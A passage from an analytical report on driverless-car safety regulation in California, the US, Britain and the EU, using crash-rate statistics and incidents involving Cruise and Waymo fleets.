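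The DMV considered requiring companies with testing permits to send in a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that the paperwork would be a burden. The DMV can still ask for the safety case or the software version when it investigates an incident.

Companies with deployment permits in California must report each vehicle's automated miles to the state's DMV every quarter and send it the full text of their federal reports on crashes in California. The DMV can therefore calculate crash rates for companies that publish no mileage, and read the narratives that NHTSA redacts. The mileage rule does not require the DMV to publish the mileage reports.

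Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The number of notices per mile would greatly understate how often the cars break the law, because officers see little of the driving.

If the DMV finds a problem, it can reduce the fleet, restrict where, when or in what weather the vehicles operate, or require a person on board. Waymo's own Safety Board can place similar limits on a release. If a hazard is imminent, the DMV can act immediately, and its order stays in force while the company waits for a hearing. No crash rate automatically triggers any of these measures.

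### No federal approval for ordinary cars

US federal law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, and none of the standards tests how well an automated system drives. A Level 4 car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal safety approval, and federal law sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate for it. Each state decides whether to allow the car on its roads.

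A vehicle that does not meet a standard needs an exemption like the one NHTSA granted Zoox. That exemption has the usual limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, and equal overall safety is one of several grounds on which NHTSA can grant one. NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, so it could require an exempt fleet to report its miles even though it does not require this of other fleets.

Most federal oversight comes after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA can open an investigation, demand records and test vehicles to check for safety defects. A manufacturer that identifies a defect must notify the agency within five working days and fix it free of charge. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, which the company can challenge in court. For a driverless fleet, a recall often means a software update, which may not require a workshop visit.

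A low overall crash rate is not a complete defense, because the legal question is whether a particular defect creates an unreasonable risk. Suppose a fault adds 0.01 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67. Nobody could detect that change in the overall rate, but engineers could find the fault by studying a single crash. Under NHTSA's 2016 guidance on automated technologies, the rarity of a failure also counts for less when the possible harm is severe.

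Recent federal proposals would change how driverless vehicles qualify for the road, but none would set a required crash rate. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which companies would accept independent assessments and report more data. That September, the Department of Transportation announced plans to rewrite equipment standards that assume a human driver. The SELF DRIVE Act, proposed in the House in early 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would raise the limit on exemptions from federal safety standards to 90,000 vehicles a year.

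With a fleet of 90,000 driverless vehicles, even a good safety case would need checking against outcomes. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 4.5 billion miles. At the national death rate for human drivers, that distance would result in about 54 deaths a year, and a fleet 20% more dangerous would cause about 11 more.

### The case for mandatory mileage reports

In July 2026, IIHS president David Harkey said the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His institute could not use 248 of its 736 crashes to calculate a rate because other companies publish so little mileage data.

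Zoox had 10 possibly police-reportable crashes in that study, including any during supervised driving. Its crash rate would be about two and a half times the human rate if its vehicles had driven 1 million miles, but about half the human rate if they had driven 5 million. The company's mileage is needed to determine which is closer, because the crash reports are consistent with both.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report miles by month, by location and by whether the vehicle was driverless or supervised, either remotely or from inside. Each detail prevents a different error:

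- Monthly figures matter because fleets grow so quickly. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, so an annual total can hide a sudden change in the crash rate.
- Location makes it possible to choose a human benchmark for the same streets.
- The operating mode stops a company from dividing its driverless crashes by miles in which a supervisor could prevent them.

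California's quarterly reports from deployed fleets meet part of this proposal, but the mileage rule itself does not require a breakdown by location. Neither California nor IIHS asks for miles by software version. Those figures would help outsiders see whether an update had made a fleet more dangerous. Monthly data could partly make up for their absence if the company also disclosed when each version entered service.

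IIHS also wants NHTSA to mark one primary record for each crash, forbid companies from redacting entire narratives, and use the same injury scale as the police. These changes would make comparisons faster and leave researchers with fewer judgments to make.

NHTSA treats the crash reports as an early warning of defects, but it also needs mileage to interpret them. If a company's crash reports double in six months, the agency should know whether its cars drove twice as far or crashed twice as often per mile. The companies already record where and how each car drives, so reporting mileage should cost them little. A stronger objection is that detailed figures could reveal business plans to competitors, but regulators could delay publication or combine the figures for small areas.

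### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an approval process for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain. To be approved, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally", which the government must judge against a published statement of safety principles. Those principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

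A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, but the Act gives no crash rate for such a driver. It also sets no minimum test mileage or maximum crash rate. The statement of safety principles could add numerical measures. Without them, a regulator would have to judge much of the driving situation by situation.

A death rate would be even harder to use in Britain than in the US. Great Britain had about 5 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2023, less than half the American rate. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it matched the average British driver. If careful and competent drivers had half the average death rate, the fleet would need 1.2 billion miles without a death to show that it matched them.

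The transport secretary authorizes vehicles, and a company takes legal responsibility for how each one drives. A service also needs a licensed operator if nobody on board is responsible for taking over. After approval, the government must monitor the vehicles' general performance and publish a report every year. It can suspend an authorization or fine a company, and specialist inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, which gives executives a strong reason to keep complete records. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

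### The EU's death rate per hour

Of these laws, the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 comes closest to setting a numerical safety target. It covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to define how much residual risk is acceptable, taking account of crash data and careful human driving. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

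At an average of 25 mph, one death in 10 million hours is one in 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million miles. That is a third of the US rate of 1.20 for human drivers. But a vehicle with exactly the US rate per mile would also meet the European target if it averaged about 8 mph. A rate per hour can therefore make a slow shuttle, or a robotaxi that spends much of its time waiting, look safer than a rate per mile would.

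No manufacturer can demonstrate this rate in testing before approval. A fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to show it with 95% confidence. When the regulation took effect, it limited production to small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 of each type a year. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each operating 12 hours a day, would need more than four and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours at 25 mph. Its two fatal crashes over those miles give a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. That interval is too wide to show whether the fleet meets the target, and the target counts deaths rather than fatal crashes.

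The fatality rate is therefore most useful as a design target. Engineers can divide it among possible causes of death to work out how reliable the brakes or sensors must be. To approve a vehicle, a national authority, usually with help from a technical testing organization, examines the manufacturer's documents, audits its safety management, and tests the vehicle on tracks and roads. After approval, the manufacturer must report serious safety problems and how the system performs in use. Member states can still decide where the vehicles may operate.

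### The UN regulation

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, includes a model of how a competent and careful human driver would react when another car cuts in. The modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver could have avoided. An approval authority can test this in an afternoon, but like Waymo's tests against its attentive-driver model, the test doesn't measure how often the vehicle gets into danger.

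The UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft of a broader global regulation in January 2026 and sent it for a vote that June. The draft does not require a set number of miles. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring in service. It has two legal forms with the same technical requirements. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, and the other is for countries that let manufacturers certify their own, such as the US.

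### A number, a safety case, or action after harm

| Regime | Minimum test mileage | Limit on crashes or deaths | Who checks, and when | Main powers after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50,000 miles per stage for cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks | None | DMV, before and after deployment | Restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
| US federal, for vehicles that meet the standards | None | None | NHTSA, after vehicles are in use | Investigate and order recalls |
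| Great Britain | None in the Act | None in the Act | Transport secretary, before and after deployment | Suspend authorization, fine the company |
| EU | None | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | National approval authority, before and after sale | Require fixes, withdraw approval |

The best reason for a regulator to set a crash-rate limit in advance is that it makes it hard for a company to redefine success after seeing its results and holds every company to the same standard. The limit has to apply to something a fleet can measure. Regulators could test a limit on injury crashes within a few million miles, but for years they could only predict whether a fleet would meet a limit on deaths. Any fixed limit also gives companies a reason to classify borderline crashes in their own favor, so regulators need independent audits.

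A regulator can examine a safety case before a company has any driverless miles, but the reviewer may lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. In California, the DMV reviews a description of the safety case and brings in outside experts only if it wants them. This review could be much weaker than an audit of the underlying evidence.

The best argument for the American federal approach is that it doesn't delay systems that are safer than human drivers. Regulators can't reliably identify such systems from a short test, but if they act after deployment, they can use real outcomes. The policy is reasonable only if they learn of problems quickly, which is hard without mandatory mileage reports.

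Safety cases work better alongside a numerical check after approval, which California already has the powers to add. Over 5 million driverless miles, a fleet at Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would average about 19 injury crashes and have less than a 5% chance of 27 or more. The DMV could therefore make 27 the trigger for an automatic review. A fleet with twice the benchmark rate would have about a 97% chance of reaching that trigger, but it would also average about 38 injury crashes, so the department should also check the count well before 5 million miles.

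## When fleets were stopped despite their crash rates

California has twice taken driverless cars off some or all of its roads after specific incidents, although both companies had published crash rates well below those of human drivers. Cruise lost its permits in 2023, and Waymo lost access to the state's freeways in 2026. In between, federal investigators examined how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses and schools, but Waymo kept them running.

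### Cruise's first million miles

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, claimed 54% fewer collisions in its first million driverless miles than human drivers would have in a similar environment. It also claimed 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Using a new human benchmark developed with the University of Michigan, Cruise raised these figures to 65%, 94% and 74% in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023).

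The new benchmark was one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. It combined two studies of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, which on their own gave 36 and 51 crashes per million miles. A combined rate can reasonably be higher than either part if each study included crashes missing from the other. But in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover suspected that the benchmark's researchers had counted some crashes twice, and noted that those researchers had chosen a higher estimate for the city than the one they were most confident in.

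A rate 65% below this benchmark is about 23 crashes per million miles. That is only 37% below the lower of the two original estimates, and 46% above the rate that Chen and Shladover calculated for Uber drivers in the city. Their own count for Cruise was much higher.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 24% |
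| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 | 0% |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 | 12% |

The comparison with Uber is unfair to Cruise if Uber drivers left more scrapes unreported. But Waymo reported under the same rules as Cruise, and its crash rate was less than a quarter of Cruise's. Cruise's mileage may also be incomplete. The company had announced a million driverless miles before mid-2023, but the state data behind the table contain only 727,000 through August. Even so, with 44 crashes, Cruise would have needed about 2.8 million miles in the city to match Uber's rate.

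The evidence on injuries was inconclusive. Cruise had two injury crashes, or 2.8 per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber drivers, but a count of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 9.9 per million miles. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to show whether driverless cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

On August 10, 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise expand its paid driverless service in San Francisco and let Waymo start charging for driverless rides there. A journalist who read the two companies' crash reports counted 102 crashes, most of them at low speed, in roughly 6 million miles (article reposted by Newsio, 2023). That is about 17 crashes per million miles for the two fleets combined, which hides how different they were.

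### The October crash and Cruise's account of it

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Techyes, 2023).

This would count as one crash in an injury-crash rate, whether or not the car had moved again. Yet pulling over was the clearest difference between the car's behavior and that of a careful human driver, who would have checked where the woman was. Other Cruise cars with the same software might also have pulled over after a similar impact.

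The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had sent NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging.

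The driving fault and the incomplete account were separate problems. Engineers could correct the driving fault with new software, and Cruise did recall its software. But after the incomplete account, officials could no longer accept the company's reports without checking them, including the crash counts behind its favorable comparisons. The DMV cited both problems, so it is unclear whether it would have suspended the whole fleet over the crash alone. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, lost its chief executive and laid off 24% of its workforce, according to Wombatech's *Human drivers crash a lot more than Waymo's software, data shows* (2023).

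### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. By then they had driven more than 100 million miles, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo traced the fault to a single software release. Waymo had long programmed its cars to stay out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated August 20, changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

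NHTSA learned from a news report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice opening its investigation that October, the agency reasoned that there had likely been other cases because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

Waymo's engineers found the cause that same month while investigating a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. The rate of this specific behavior revealed the fault, which the injury-crash rate would not have shown because the cars hit nobody. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17, and counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

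Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo vehicles, one while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses load and unload, and Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its software changes were sufficient.

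Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo also cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That record bears on how dangerous the violations were, since a car that wrongly passes a bus can still brake for a child. But it could not establish that the cars would obey bus stop arms in the future.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Human drivers evidently often pass stopped school buses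 illegally too. But the worker's error shows that correcting the driving software was not enough, because a remote worker could still send the car past the bus.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on November 6, 2026, into whether Waymo's school bus recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency identified came after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that such an inquiry is not a finding that the correction failed, and quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, before and after the correction, would be more useful than that total.

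### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the child had minor injuries and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby.

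NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough before the impact, including in its speed, as well as whether it braked quickly enough and what it did afterward. Speed matters a great deal. Suppose a child appears 10 meters ahead of a car that takes half a second to start braking and then slows by 7 meters per second every second. At 25 mph, the car hits the child at about 18 mph, but at 15 mph it stops with more than 3 meters to spare.

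A test that begins when the child appears would miss that difference. So would a comparison of crash rates, because one more or one fewer injured pedestrian hardly changes Waymo's reduction of about 93% in such crashes. But if the cars regularly drive too fast past hidden children at drop-off time, the fault is worth correcting even in a fleet that rarely hits pedestrians. No authority stopped the fleet over this collision, and one case of a child running out from behind an SUV would have been weak grounds for doing so. In late November, NHTSA and the NTSB were still investigating.

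### California's freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The following year, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Dates in 2026 | Known events | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and later recalled its software |
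| October 1 to November 9 | 11 | California's ban, a nationwide pause and another recall |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo said that in the May events the software either did not recognize the construction zone or prioritized avoiding another hazard, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). In a post reproduced in Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), a passenger described his car driving through cones and swerving around trucks. The cars returned to the freeways with updated software around the end of July.

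On November 5, three Waymo vehicles entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways on November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" to public safety (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone events had involved no collisions or injuries.

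At the time, the company had published an injury-crash rate 82% below its human benchmark, but that figure covers surface streets and was hardly evidence about freeways. Even an excellent freeway crash rate would not have answered the DMV's objection. The deciding factor was that incidents had recurred after a correction, in places where people were working. The department's spokesman said that the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to those of May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

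Waymo then halted freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its operating areas, including Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On November 19, it filed two recalls, one of them over the closed lanes. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer directing traffic and then lost sight of the officer (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

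Waymo had finished the software update for hand signals by November 6. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that on November 30 the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. California will lift its ban once Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The cars still drive on surface streets.

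### Why the average barely moves

A fault adds to the injury-crash rate in proportion to how often the cars meet a situation where it can occur, how often they fail in that situation, and how often a failure injures someone. If any of these is small, the fault barely changes the average rate.

Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 23 million miles between October 1 and November 9. It had 11 closed-lane events in that period, about one every 2 million miles. If one in ten such events injured somebody, the fault would raise the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to about 0.72 per million miles. Detecting a change that small would take nearly 2 billion miles of driving.

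Someone who knows about the closures can make a much better prediction. If the cars have entered 3 of the last 10 closures they met, a reasonable estimate of the chance that they enter the next one is about 30%, however many safe miles they have driven elsewhere. One Waymo's mistake is evidence about the next Waymo because both run the same software, whereas one person misreading a row of cones is little evidence about the next person. Five cars made the same kind of mistake in Phoenix on one day in April, and seven did so around San Francisco on one day in May.

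Shared software also makes such faults easier to stop, since the company can route every other car away from a closed road within minutes of the first error. No authority had such control over the five drivers who passed the school bus in Austin. So it is reasonable to expect more of a company that knows about a fault than of human drivers with the same failure rate. That expectation is weaker when nobody had reason to foresee the fault, or when engineers can't correct it without making the cars worse at something more important.

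### The cost of stopping a safer fleet

Waymo's defenders can reply that stopping its cars also leads to injuries. Waymo (2026) estimated that its fleet, driving just over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, a regulator who halts the whole fleet over violations that have hurt nobody accepts certain harm to prevent harm that might never happen.

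The cost depends on what people do when the robotaxis are gone. If q is the number of human-driven miles that replace each robotaxi mile, H the human injury-crash rate and F the fleet's, then

extra injury crashes per mile of stopped driving = q × H − F.

If people drove all of the halted miles instead (q = 1), a halt would cause about 3.1 extra injury crashes per million miles, or 12 a week, based on Waymo's published rates. If they replaced only half of the miles, because some had been empty trips and some passengers took a train instead, there would be about 5 extra injury crashes a week. This is a strong argument against a long shutdown of all of Waymo's service. It is much weaker for Cruise, whose advantage in injuries was based on two crashes and whose overall crash rate was about four times Waymo's.

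Nor does it apply directly to the freeway ban, which did not affect Waymo's surface-street service. The relevant comparison is between the crashes that Waymo's cars prevent on freeways and the harm they might do in closed lanes. Suppose the fleet drove half a million freeway miles a week and, apart from any harm in closed lanes, had 0.5 fewer injury crashes per million miles there than human drivers. Its 11 events would then be about 3.9 per million freeway miles, and the ban would reduce injuries if more than about one event in eight would have injured somebody.

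Eleven events without an injury are too few to show whether the risk is above or below that level. They are compatible with an injury risk of up to 24% per event, or higher if several cars entered the same closure, because those events are not independent. Severity also matters, since a road worker hit at freeway speed is likely to die, while many of the injuries a robotaxi prevents are minor.

The two sides would disagree less if Waymo published its freeway miles and crashes, the number of closures its cars encountered, how fast the cars were going when they entered, and how close they came to workers. If the cars had entered empty lanes slowly and had a much lower freeway injury rate than human drivers, the ban would probably do more harm than good. The ban would be easy to justify if they had passed close to road crews at speed, even if the fleet had an excellent average safety record.

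A narrow restriction can also give up very little safety benefit. If Waymo drove 50,000 miles a week in Austin during the hours when school buses load and unload, then by its own figures for the city, staying off the streets at those times would mean failing to prevent about one injury crash every seven weeks. That is a small loss if the pause lasts a few weeks while engineers check a correction, but it is hard to justify if the pause continues for years after the fault has gone.

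How long a restriction should last depends on evidence about the situation that prompted it. To test how its cars handle freeway closures, Waymo could send them past real closures with a supervisor on board and count how many they enter. If they passed 60 varied closures without entering any, and without the supervisor having to stop them, Waymo could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 closures without a failure. Another 100 million miles on city streets would provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle freeway closures.
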